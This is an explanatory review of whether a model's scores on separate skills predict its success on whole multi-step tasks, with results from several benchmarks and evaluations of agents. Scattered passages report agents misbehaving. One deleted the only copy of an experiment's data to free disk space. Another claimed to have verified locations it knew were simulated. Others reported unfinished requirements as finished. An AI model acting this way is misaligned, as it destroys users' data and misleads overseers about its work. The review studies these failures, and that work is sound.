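Correlated errors can't fully explain the GSM8K results, because they can't raise the success rate on whole problems above the model's accuracy at the weakest skill those problems need. Granite 2B solved 83% of whole problems, but its highest score on any of the 15 skills was also 83%, and it scored below 70% on most of them.

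The oddest score is for "extracting quantitative data from narrative text", or finding the relevant numbers in a story. The six models got only 11% to 29% of these steps right. Yet in a group of ten GSM8K problems that needed this skill and two others, five models solved all ten and the sixth solved nine. Ten problems is a small sample, but a model that could rarely find the numbers in a story would not solve nearly all of them. Either the separate test must have been harder than the same step inside a problem, or the grader marked many good answers wrong.

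All six models also did better than the product baseline on the two groups of time problems described above. Multiplying Qwen 7B's scores for the five steps of a duration problem gives 17%, but the model solved 67% of these problems. Correlated errors could account for this difference, because its lowest score on any skill in those problems was 70%.

Isolated scores look too high if someone uses their average to predict performance on the whole task. Granite 8B averaged 39% on the time skills but solved only 32% of the time problems. That gap doesn't show that any skill got worse in combination, because averaging the scores is the wrong way to calculate the prediction.

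An and colleagues argue that isolated tests overestimate ability by comparing a skill's accuracy in isolation with how often it is a bottleneck. They point to skills that seem "relatively well mastered in isolation" but are often bottlenecks, including date parsing and arithmetic on durations. However, the models scored only 23% to 35% on date parsing, which is far from mastery. Even a skill with 70% accuracy will cause many failures if hundreds of problems need it, so a skill can often be a bottleneck even when its isolated score is accurate.

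### What the isolated questions may have looked like

The paper includes the prompts for splitting problems, answering steps, grading and labeling, but none specifically for the isolated test. Under the splitting prompt, the teacher must describe each action without giving its result. For example, one step of the egg problem is to multiply the number of eggs sold by $2, which no model could do without knowing how many eggs Janet sold.

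The models nevertheless got 75% to 87% of such unit-price steps right, so they must usually have had the missing numbers. The published prompt for answering steps, which the teacher used, contains the whole problem and all its steps in order. If the six models received the same prompt, they could see the surrounding problem and use their own earlier answers, which would make the test much less isolated than its name suggests.

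Grading could explain some of the low scores. A grading model compared each answer with the teacher's, which works well for a sum but less well for a step with several reasonable answers. For example, when asked to extract the data from the egg story, one model might give only the 16 eggs laid each day, and another might list all four numbers. Either answer could be marked wrong if the teacher had given the other, even though both models could go on to solve the problem.

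### When a model takes a different route

Step scores can underestimate performance on the full task even when the evaluator tests every step in its proper place. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined a way to estimate low success rates on difficult agent tasks. An evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. Each rate therefore assumes that the previous milestones succeeded, unlike the rates in the usual product baseline.

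The researchers tried the method on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent had submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task.

But users usually care only about the final answer. When Højmark and colleagues graded only that, the estimates were consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks. The agents could reach the right answer without passing every milestone in the prescribed order. The words in a crossword, for example, can be filled in in any order. The researchers deliberately chose tasks with a strict sequence of steps, so they expect the problem to be worse on more open-ended work.

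The same thing could happen in STaD. A teacher model may subtract Janet's 3 eggs and then her 4, while another model adds them first and subtracts 7. The second model never produces the teacher's intermediate result of 13, but it still gets $18.

### How to test the claim directly

An and colleagues see isolated tests and scaffolding as complementary. The first can reveal a missing skill, and the second can show how much help a model needs to finish a real problem. They limit their findings to small and medium-sized models on mathematical reasoning, and to tasks with definite intermediate answers, so the method would be of little use for judging how well a model writes a CV.

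Running both tests on the same problems could settle whether testing skills separately overestimates performance on whole problems. An evaluator would take the problems for which a model gets every step right separately and count how many it still fails as a whole, as Alazraki and colleagues did in AgentCoMa. Scaffolding could then show which intermediate results the model needed for each failed problem. An and colleagues had the same models attempt both the steps and the whole problems, but they report averages by skill, which can't show whether the models failed problems whose steps they could do.

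## Do errors multiply over long agent tasks?

An agent using a web browser or command line can need dozens or hundreds of steps to complete a single task. If its errors were independent, it would rarely complete such a task, even with high accuracy at each step. Agents often do much better than this, although they still succeed less often on long tasks than on single steps.

### The same segments alone and in chains

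The most direct comparison comes from *APIFlow-Bench*, a benchmark built by researchers at the software company Postman. Its tasks involve APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. In one task, a program that collects a reading every night has stopped working because its access token has expired. The error message gives the address for renewing the token. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the latest reading, and report it with its reference number.

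The tasks take place in 13 simulated systems, or "worlds", most of which have a storyline of 20 segments like this one. The researchers tested agents on each segment separately, with the earlier work already done. They also tested agents on chains, where the agent starts at the beginning of the storyline and receives a single goal from a later segment. Nineteen models each attempted every task five times.

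The models succeeded 92.9% of the time on single segments and 74.4% of the time on chains of 20, so the single-segment score overestimated success on the chains by 18.5 points. The product baseline, which multiplies the segment scores, was 41.4% for those chains, an underestimate of 33 points.

The researchers multiplied each model's scores separately within each world before averaging, so differences in model ability or world difficulty can't explain why the product was too low.

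Success also didn't fall steadily as the chains got longer. These are the results, in percent, for four of the models. They include some chains that no model ever completed, which the 74.4% leaves out:

| Model | One segment | 5 segments | 10 segments | 15 segments | 20 segments | One-segment score to the 20th power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9 | 92.3 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 35 |
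| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 92.3 | 68.3 | 72.7 | 69.1 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.6 | 98.5 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 69.1 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 76.7 | 67.7 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 43.6 | 0.5 |

If errors multiplied, doubling the length of a chain would square the success rate. GPT-5.4 mini would have dropped from 45% on 10 segments to about 20% on 20 segments, but it scored 43.6%.

### Why the chains beat the product baseline

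One likely reason is that successes are correlated. A model that handles the early segments of a world tends to handle the later ones too, which can raise its overall success rate far above the product of its success rates on the individual segments.

The other likely reason is that an agent can pass a 20-segment chain without completing every segment. Only some segments depend on earlier ones, and the grader checks only the final segment and any earlier results it depends on. Half of the successful runs on the 20-segment chains used 14 or fewer tool calls, which is less than one per segment.

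This makes the 74.4% hard to interpret. Four independent steps at 92.9% accuracy would also succeed about 74% of the time. The result could mean that a typical chain needed only about four of its segments, or that it needed many more and the errors were strongly correlated. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A benchmark can make the first explanation less likely by checking that every part of a task is necessary, as *CrossSWE* (2026) does for programming tasks that involve several collections of code.

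The failures were also concentrated in very few tasks. The models made 855 attempts at the 20-segment chains in nine worlds, and 219 failed. All but 50 of the failures came from two worlds, where success rates were 4% and 18%. In the other seven, the models succeeded in about 92% of attempts, almost the same as on single segments. Nearly all of the average drop from 93% to 74% therefore comes from two chains.

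In those two worlds, the agents usually left the simulated system in the correct state but then gave a final answer that contained a wrong value, lacked a required field, or wasn't in the required form. When 19 models keep failing the same task in the same way, the instructions may be unclear, or the models may share a weakness. Either way, these failures are poor evidence that each extra step adds a fixed chance of failure.

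The researchers had already set aside 18 of the 226 chains because no model ever completed them. These chains can be completed, since a reference solution for each passes the grader. But the grader checks intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention, and the researchers didn't determine whether these checks or the difficulty of the tasks caused the failures. Including the two excluded chains that have 20 segments lowers average success at that length from 74.4% to 60.9%.

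Even with these chains, there are only eleven worlds with 20 segments, so the results for individual models are very uncertain. GPT-5.5's 72.7%, for example, has a 90% confidence interval of 45.5% to 90.9%, which overlaps every other model's interval.

### What recovery does to the arithmetic

An agent can also beat the product baseline by fixing its own errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model of three states. A run can be clean, contaminated by an error that the agent could still fix, or failed for good. At each step, it stays in its present state or moves to another with these probabilities, which they chose only as an example:

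| State before the step | Clean after it | Contaminated after it | Failed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Contaminated | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Failed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A contaminated run is five times as likely to become clean at the next step as to fail, so the agent eventually fixes five errors out of six. This reduces the effective failure rate from 3% per step to about 0.5%. After 100 steps, the run has about a 58% chance of being clean. If the agent could never fix an error, the chance would be 0.97^100, or about 5%.

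The agent makes new errors at the same rate in both cases, so a test of separate steps would give a score of 97% either way. Without recovery, an agent would need about 99.5% accuracy per step to do as well. A skill profile that leaves out the ability to notice and fix errors can therefore miss most of what determines success on a long task.

### How often agents catch their mistakes

Real agents seem to recover much less often than in this example. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal, or analyzed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

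In 38.5% of those runs, the agent never noticed the mistake. When it did notice, it was usually because an error message appeared. Without a visible sign like that, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

These numbers cover only serious mistakes, meaning decisions that were wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led away from any path that could still solve the task. An agent may also make many smaller slips and correct them immediately. About 43% of the failed runs had no single first mistake that decided the outcome. The three-state model describes those runs less well because they have no clear moment when they became contaminated.

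Recovery from mistakes depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents working on software overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because tests often exposed the problem and confirmed the repair. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. The same model might therefore do well on one long task and badly on another of equal length because only the first has good tests.

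Mistakes also came in clusters. Software agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For agents in a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the gap probably arises because harder tasks produce more mistakes throughout, and part may arise because models continue the pattern of their earlier errors.

An agent can take a correct step without fixing an earlier mistake. For example, it can choose the wrong file and then edit it perfectly. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the annotators had labeled the last step as correct. The 40.4% therefore doesn't mean that software agents recover from 60% of their mistakes at the next step.

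A run can also cause damage that its success score doesn't reflect. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then completed the task and passed the final check. In the three-state model, this run would be clean or failed for good, depending on whether the evaluator cared about the lost data.

### Evidence that agents don't use

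Wang and colleagues looked more closely at 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 68 of these runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the final failure. The agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued as before. One agent, for example, noted that some distances were simulated but still reported verifying the locations of several gyms.

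In 34 runs, the agents responded to a suspected problem, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but they never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

A published log from a simulated company shows how this can happen. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer without correcting its mistake. A separate test of sending messages would not have revealed this problem.

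The 95 runs can't show how often agents recover, because Wang and colleagues included only failed ones. They also used a language model to annotate the runs and haven't yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators.

They also found that some failures had nothing to do with the agents' skills. In 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent directing the work. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. An evaluator who counted these as failures to combine skills would overstate the composition gap.

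Better checking can raise success without changing the agent. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes in records of agents' runs. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software.

### Does failure have a constant rate?

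The length of a task can also be measured in time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. He found that this fitted Kwa and colleagues' data on research and engineering tasks of different lengths.

Under this rule, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person one hour, it completes a quarter of the two-hour tasks and an eighth of the three-hour tasks. In general, if the half-life is h, the success rate on tasks of length t is

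0.5 to the power (t/h).

In Forethought's version of the same essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord suggests the rule could arise because a task has many steps and failing any one of them could end the attempt. This is the same reasoning as the product baseline, with minutes in place of steps.

Ord has since changed his mind. According to Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a later analysis by Gus Hamilton shows that the failure rate probably declines over the course of a task. Hamilton added a second number, K, which lets the failure rate change with time. The success rate becomes

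0.5 to the power (t/h)^K.

If K is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if K is below 1, it declines. To see the difference, take an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks and suppose K is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration:

| Time a person would need | Success with a constant failure rate | Success if K is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
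| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

The constant rate overestimates the agent's success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. An evaluator who used it to extrapolate from one-hour tasks would greatly underestimate how often the agent could finish a day's work.

The rate can decline even if an agent doesn't get better as it works. The runs that last longest may be those on easy tasks, as in the earlier example with easy and hard tasks. The different lengths also come from different tasks, so long tasks may differ from short ones in ways other than length.

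The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. Khanal and colleagues found that Qwen3 30B did worse on long tasks than the product baseline predicted. A constant failure rate may still be a reasonable first guess when nothing else is known, but it shouldn't be used to rule out success on a task much longer than those tested.

### Finishing most of the parts but not the whole job

In software development, agents often complete much of a job without finishing it. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 real bug fixes and new features that each required changes in two or three repositories (separate collections of code). An agent succeeded only if every repository passed all its tests.

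The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex program, got at least one repository right in 83.3% of the tasks but completed only 42.5% of them. Multiplying the success rates for individual repositories is enough to explain this gap, without any added difficulty from combining them. In tasks with two repositories, the agent got 63.1% of the repositories right. If successes were independent, it would have completed 39.8% of these tasks, and it completed 43.0%. For tasks with three repositories, the same calculation gives 29.6%, and the agent completed 38.5%.

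These repository scores came from the same runs as the task scores, so they can't show whether working on all the repositories at once made the agent worse. To test this, the researchers also ran the agent separately in each repository for 89 of the tasks, with the same instructions. The agent completed 36 of these tasks when it worked on all the repositories together, and got every repository right in 32 when it worked on them separately.

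The overall difference is small, but the results varied more by type of task. Separate runs did better on bug fixes, completing 13 of 29 compared with 10 for combined runs, but worse on new features, completing 19 of 60 compared with 26. Looking at one repository at a time may help an agent concentrate on a bug, but new features often require it to see how the repositories fit together. In one combined run, the agent compared two repositories that had to behave the same way and corrected a difference between them. When it worked on them separately, it got both wrong.

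The separate runs helped mostly when the agent had left out a change in the combined run. Of the failed repositories that the agent hadn't changed in the combined run, 60% succeeded in a separate run, compared with only 9% of those it had tried to change but got wrong. In one omission, the agent recognized that two repositories needed a repair but stopped after fixing the first.

The agent completed twelve tasks only in the combined runs and eight only in the separate runs. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next under the same conditions. The separate runs also used about three times as many requests to the model. Even so, the experiment shows that isolated scores can be too low because the surrounding task sometimes contains useful information.

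### Missing requirements and failed combinations

An agent can also fail because nobody has told it everything the job requires. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests this in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a short assignment description and has to find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and searching the company's records. It then writes code that has to pass hidden tests.

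The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026, in German) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 8 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7.

Again, most of this difference could come from requiring every test to pass. If an assignment had only six tests and the model had an independent 63% chance of passing each one, it would pass all six about 6% of the time. The tests also grade code that the agent wrote while doing the whole assignment, so the 63% doesn't measure its accuracy on isolated skills.

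A further experiment gives better evidence about the cause. When two of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, received all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but didn't complete any more of the assignments. Missing information therefore explains some of the failed tests, but other problems still prevented the models from finishing. However, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement in completion because the models completed so few assignments.

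Some of these problems involved keeping track of the work. Claude Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions about a topic to the right person, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off a question, the agent often didn't ask again. It also left some features incomplete after learning what they required, and 31% of the requirements that agents reported as finished failed their tests. A separate test of choosing the right colleague would have produced a high score without detecting these failures.

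*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates missing requirements from other failures in a more controlled way. It contains 303 programming repairs with two sets of tests, one to check that the bug is gone and the other to check an additional requirement based on comments by real code reviewers. In one example, a program should report an error when it receives an unsupported type of data, and the additional requirement is that the error message names the type.

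Each model attempted the repairs once with the additional requirement in its instructions and once without it. The tests were the same both times. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Bug fixed, requirement not given | Both satisfied, requirement not given | Bug fixed, requirement given | Both satisfied, requirement given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 41.3 | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.0 | 38.0 | 66.7 | 42.9 |
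| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.6 | 36.3 | 61.7 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 4.3 |

When GPT-5.5 was not given the requirement, it fixed the bug 34 percentage points more often than it passed both sets of tests. Including the requirement reduced this gap to 22 points, so missing information accounted for about a third of the original gap. Across the four models, 221 of the 644 repairs that fixed the bug still violated a requirement the model had received.

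These violations might not all come from trouble combining two goals. He and colleagues didn't include a third version of each task that asked only for the additional requirement, so some models may have been unable to satisfy it even without having to fix a bug.

There is also some evidence that the additional requirement interfered with bug fixing. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 71.6% of the bugs when it wasn't told about the requirement and 61.7% when it was. The other models also fixed fewer bugs, although the drop for GPT-5.5 was less than a percentage point. He and colleagues suggest that the requirement may have made the repairs more complicated or led the models away from simpler solutions. Each model had only one attempt per condition, so this needs further testing.

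### Estimating the chance of a dangerous success

Evaluators also use scores on separate steps to judge whether a model could do something dangerous, such as set up a copy of itself on another computer. A model might succeed at this so rarely that direct tests would need thousands of runs. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed handling such cases with the milestone method that Højmark and colleagues later examined.

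Suppose a task has four milestones and the model passes each one 10% of the time. Multiplying the four rates gives an estimated success rate of one in 10,000 for the whole task. An evaluator who ran the whole task 400 times would probably see no successes and learn little more than that success is rare. Using those 400 attempts to test each milestone 100 times would usually give an estimate within about a factor of two of the product.

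But the product can be much lower than the true success rate if the agent can finish the task another way. Suppose the first two milestones are to find a password and use it to log in, but the agent sometimes finds a computer where someone is already logged in. It could then finish the task despite failing both milestones. For the same reason, the estimates in Højmark and colleagues' experiments were too low for most tasks when any route to the final answer counted as success.

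Suppose such a shortcut makes the true success rate 1%. A developer relying on the estimate of 0.01% might release the model without safeguards against this use. Someone who could make 100 independent attempts would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 1% under the estimate. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them after discovering the error.

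An underestimate is generally more dangerous than an overestimate. An overestimate might delay a useful model or lead to restrictions that inconvenience legitimate users, but the developer can usually run more tests and relax the restrictions later.

For a company that wants an agent to pay its invoices, overestimating the agent's reliability is usually worse than underestimating it. An overestimate could lead the company to trust an unreliable agent with its money, while an underestimate would mean missing out on some savings. Whether the product baseline is a cautious or reckless forecast can therefore depend on what it is used for.

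The two purposes also require different measures of success. In *APIFlow-Bench*, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 68.5% of its attempts across all tasks. With five attempts at each task, it completed at least 85% of the tasks at least once, but only 42% all five times. The 85% figure is more relevant to someone who can keep trying until an attack works, and the 42% figure to a company that needs the agent to work every time.

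An evaluator who wants to avoid underestimating a danger could use the upper limit, which is 10% in the example with four milestones, instead of the product. But a shortcut around the milestones would make this limit wrong too. Evaluators therefore also need to run the whole task and accept any route to the dangerous result, even though detecting a rare success would again take thousands of runs.

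## How well do skill profiles predict success on whole tasks?

One way to forecast success on a whole task is to multiply a model's accuracies on skills tested separately, but this predicted far too little success on the long chains of APIFlow-Bench. Researchers have also estimated skill profiles from large collections of benchmark results and tried other rules for combining skills. Some of these profiles predict performance on new short questions quite well, but there is much less evidence about long tasks.

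A skill profile might predict any of three things: whether a model will correctly answer new questions like those used to build the profile, how models will score and rank on a different benchmark, or how often a model will finish a long task that combines many of the skills.

A skill profile can rank models correctly and still be a poor estimate of how often they complete long tasks. Suppose three models are 90%, 95% and 99% accurate at every skill, with independent errors. On a 20-step task where every step must be correct, they will succeed about 12%, 36% and 82% of the time. The skill scores put the models in the right order, but the first model usually fails the task despite scoring 90% on every skill.

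### Building a profile from benchmark results

Moayeri and colleagues had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each benchmark question and label the skill used in each step. GPT-4o gave every skill several labels, from broad to narrow, so recognizing a treble clef also counted as symbol identification, visual recognition and perception. Broad labels cover more questions, so their averages are more reliable, while narrow labels identify a weakness more precisely. Only 278 of about 128,000 different labels covered at least 100 questions.

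Three other models judged 94.1% of a sample of these labels relevant, and people who checked a smaller sample accepted 95.7%. The labels were relevant about as often when GPT-4o had answered the question wrongly. In the music problem mentioned earlier, for example, GPT-4o misread B flat and C as B and E, but the step did require reading notes. These checks show that a model needs the named skills, but not that the list of skills is complete.

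*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges skills in a tree instead of a flat list. A language model describes the ability that each question requires. Software groups similar descriptions and repeatedly splits the groups, and a language model names each group. To find a weakness, EvalTree tests whether accuracy in a branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. If only part of the branch is weak, it moves down to the smaller branches. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions involving counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those involving geometry with trigonometry.

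Both methods start from the questions, but *SkillVerse* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from critiques of the answers. A grading model compares two models' answers and writes a critique, which the method splits into single claims, such as that one model failed to identify cities in Eastern Europe. It then groups the claims into a tree of skills, and a model's score for each skill is the share of claims in that branch that are positive. A travel plan can therefore earn credit for listing the right number of cities and lose credit for its tone. The scores depend on the grader, though. When Tian and colleagues compared critiques by Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the correlation was only 0.65.

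### Slips and lucky guesses

In educational testing, "cognitive diagnosis models" estimate which skills a student has from the student's answers. The simplest one, called DINA, treats each skill as something a student either has or hasn't mastered. A student who has mastered every skill a question needs will answer it correctly, apart from an occasional slip. Anyone else will get it wrong, apart from an occasional lucky guess. If s is the chance of a slip and g the chance of a lucky guess, the chance of a correct answer is

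1 − s for a student with all the required skills, and g for everyone else.

Suppose a question needs both subtraction and multiplication, with a 5% chance of a slip and a 20% chance of a lucky guess. A language model with both skills will answer correctly 95% of the time. A model that lacks one or both will answer correctly 20% of the time.

An evaluator can also use the answers to estimate whether the model has both skills. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time if it has both and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If the chance that it has both starts at 50%, a correct answer raises it to 83%, because (0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) is about 0.83. A second correct answer to a similar question raises it to 96%. A wrong first answer would instead lower it to 6%, and the evaluator would then need a question on subtraction alone to find out which skill was missing.

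Unlike the product baseline, DINA applies a single slip rate to the whole question. If a question requires ten skills and the slip rate is 5%, a model that has mastered all ten has a 95% chance of answering correctly. If the model could slip separately on each skill at that rate, its chance would be about 60%. Evaluators using DINA for long tasks would therefore have to measure the slip rate on long tasks, since they can't infer it from short questions.

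Arda and colleagues describe DINA in *SkillEval* (October 2026) but use a more flexible related method, which they fitted to the results of 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. A language model's mastery of each of 100 skills can take any value from 0 to 1. For every skill a question needs, the method subtracts the question's difficulty from the model's mastery, then scales the result by how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A small neural network turns these numbers into a probability of success.

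The network can learn that a question needs two skills together, or that one skill can stand in for another. Its only restriction is that greater mastery can never lower the predicted success rate, so it can't represent one skill interfering with another, as the trained blocks did in *When Skills Fail to Compose*.

Arda and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions. The figures are the percentages of models that answered correctly:

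| Question | Both skills mastered | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a series of book trades (tracking events, tracking objects) | 74 | 33 | 22 | 10 |
| Following a writing instruction (word limits, Urdu dialogue) | 93 | 97 | 42 | 12 |

The first question seems to need both skills, while mastering word limits was enough for the second. But the researchers chose only these two questions as examples, and models that master both skills may also be stronger in other ways. DINA would fit the first question only roughly, because it would give every model missing one or both skills the same chance of success.

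### New questions from the same benchmarks

SkillEval predicts a model's overall score on unseen questions from the five benchmarks well, with a correlation of 0.989 between predicted and actual scores. But averaging over many questions hides a lot of error, and predictions for single answers were much weaker. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, SkillEval gave the correct one a higher predicted chance of success about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. IRTNet, a rival method whose abilities are unnamed, reached 75%.

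To see how much SkillEval improves on a plain average, Arda and colleagues tried to predict the benchmark scores of 200 language models that it hadn't seen before, using a limited number of answers from each. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Answers from the new model | Plain share correct | SkillEval, random questions | SkillEval, questions it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.7 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
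| 100 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

SkillEval's advantage over the plain share correct is large with 20 answers and almost gone with 500. The plain share correct is also a weak baseline with 20 answers, because 20 random questions leave only a few for each benchmark. Assuming that every new model was average gave an error of 9.5 points, which was smaller than the error of the plain share correct even with 100 answers. SkillEval's main benefit here is that an evaluator can ask fewer questions.

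The profile did little to help predict which questions a particular model would get right. On the same coin-toss scale, SkillEval scored 68% when it treated the new model as average and 69% after using all 7,618 available answers. Most of its success here came from identifying questions that were hard for all models.

The researchers also checked whether the 100 skills revealed anything that simpler scores didn't. A model's estimated mastery of a skill had a correlation of 0.73 with its accuracy on new questions for that skill, partly because strong models do well at most things. Controlling for overall accuracy reduced the correlation to 0.35, and with shuffled skill labels it was still 0.22. Controlling instead for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks reduced it to 0.02, so average subtask scores contained nearly all the information in the skill profile.

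A skill profile can still help decide which model should answer which question. Choosing models with SkillEval gave correct answers 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest single model. Moayeri and colleagues chose among GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a similar way, and improved accuracy by about 3% across 12 benchmarks. They scored each model by a weighted average of its accuracies on the relevant skills, which they acknowledge ignores any extra difficulty from using certain skills together.

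The weaknesses EvalTree identified also appeared on new questions. Accuracy in the weak branches was generally below the chosen threshold, and a stricter threshold generally selected questions the model did even worse on. Extra training aimed at Llama 3.1 8B's weak branches raised its MATH score 2.5 times as much as extra training on mathematics in general. This is good evidence that the model was weak in those skills, but it doesn't show how often the model would finish a task that combined them.

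### Results on other benchmarks

Predicting accuracy on a different benchmark is a harder test of a skill profile because the new questions may need other skills, or the same skills in a different form. Moayeri and colleagues compared models' skill accuracies on benchmarks that mostly include images with those on MMLU-Pro, which contains only text. For each of the three models, the correlation across skills was at least 0.79. The correlations may be high partly because some skills are hard for every model. Better evidence is that using skill scores to choose a model for each MMLU-Pro question improved accuracy by 3.5% to 6.8%, even though most of the scores came from the other benchmarks.

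EvalTree's strong and weak branches also carried over from MATH to a set of college mathematics problems, and from one collection of chatbot conversations to two others. The new benchmarks were similar to the originals.

SkillEval did much worse when Arda and colleagues removed two whole benchmarks from its training data. Its predictions for single answers on the two benchmarks were slightly worse than a coin toss, at 47%. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, it chose models that were right 47.0% of the time, about the same as the strongest single model. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, the models it chose were right only 41.0% of the time. Choosing models at random would have scored 43.7%, and the strongest single model scored 73.1%. Skills missing from the training data explain only part of this failure, because 77% of the IFEval questions involved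 only skills that appeared there.

Tian and colleagues tested whether a skill profile could help predict a model's weaknesses on new kinds of task. They gave GPT-4o a report on Gemini 1.5 Flash's skills and had it propose tasks that Gemini would do badly. They then collected 150 prompts for each task they kept and tested Gemini on them. Gemini succeeded 55% of the time on average, compared with 77% on tasks that GPT-4o had proposed without being given any scores. The paper's abstract describes this as predicting weaknesses with a "55% success rate", but the figure is Gemini's success rate on the tasks, so a lower number would have meant a better prediction.

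One proposed task was a chain of riddles in which each solution depended on the one before. Gemini succeeded 46% of the time. GPT-4o had correctly predicted that the task would be difficult, but it didn't predict a success rate.

### Factors and general scales

Researchers can identify skills from patterns in models' scores instead of naming the skills first. In *IQ Test for LLMs*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis, a method from intelligence testing, to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The method finds tasks on which the same models tend to do well or badly and explains these patterns with a small number of underlying factors. The researchers found eight factors, which they treated as skills.

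Each task has a "loading" on each factor, which shows how strongly the factor affects scores on that task. The method predicts a model's score relative to other models by multiplying the model's level on each factor by the task's loading on that factor, then adding the results. A strength in one skill can therefore make up for a weakness in another.

To predict scores on a task outside the original set, the researchers ran 12 of the models on it, used the results to estimate the eight loadings, and then predicted the other models' scores. For tasks similar to the original ones, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.85. Predictions were worse for less typical tasks, such as bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. This method can save a lot of testing, but it requires running 12 models on the new task first, so the predictions don't come from skills alone.

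Maimon and colleagues also compared the models' skill scores with their rankings in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. For the 13 models with both scores and rankings, the average of the eight skill scores correlated with the rankings at 0.73. Instruction following and graduate-level reasoning each correlated below 0.3. A profile can therefore help predict which chatbot people will prefer even if some of its skills aren't relevant.

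The strongest case that profiles predict performance on unfamiliar tasks comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. Their method estimates how much of each general ability a question demands and how much of that ability a model has. A separate predictor uses the question's demands to estimate the model's chance of success. Zhou and colleagues report high predictive power for individual questions, including ones from new tasks and benchmarks.

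*Scales++* (2025) uses these scales to choose smaller test sets. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale, using 18 rubrics that cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information, along with several kinds of knowledge. The egg problem would presumably get low ratings for quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information, and a zero for knowledge of social science.

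Factor analysis derives abilities from scores, whereas the general scales define them in advance. The *ADELE technical blog*, by members of the same team, explains that defining abilities in advance assumes all cognitive tasks share a moderate number of basic abilities. If that is right, a new benchmark needs only new ratings and doesn't have to be tested on a group of models first.

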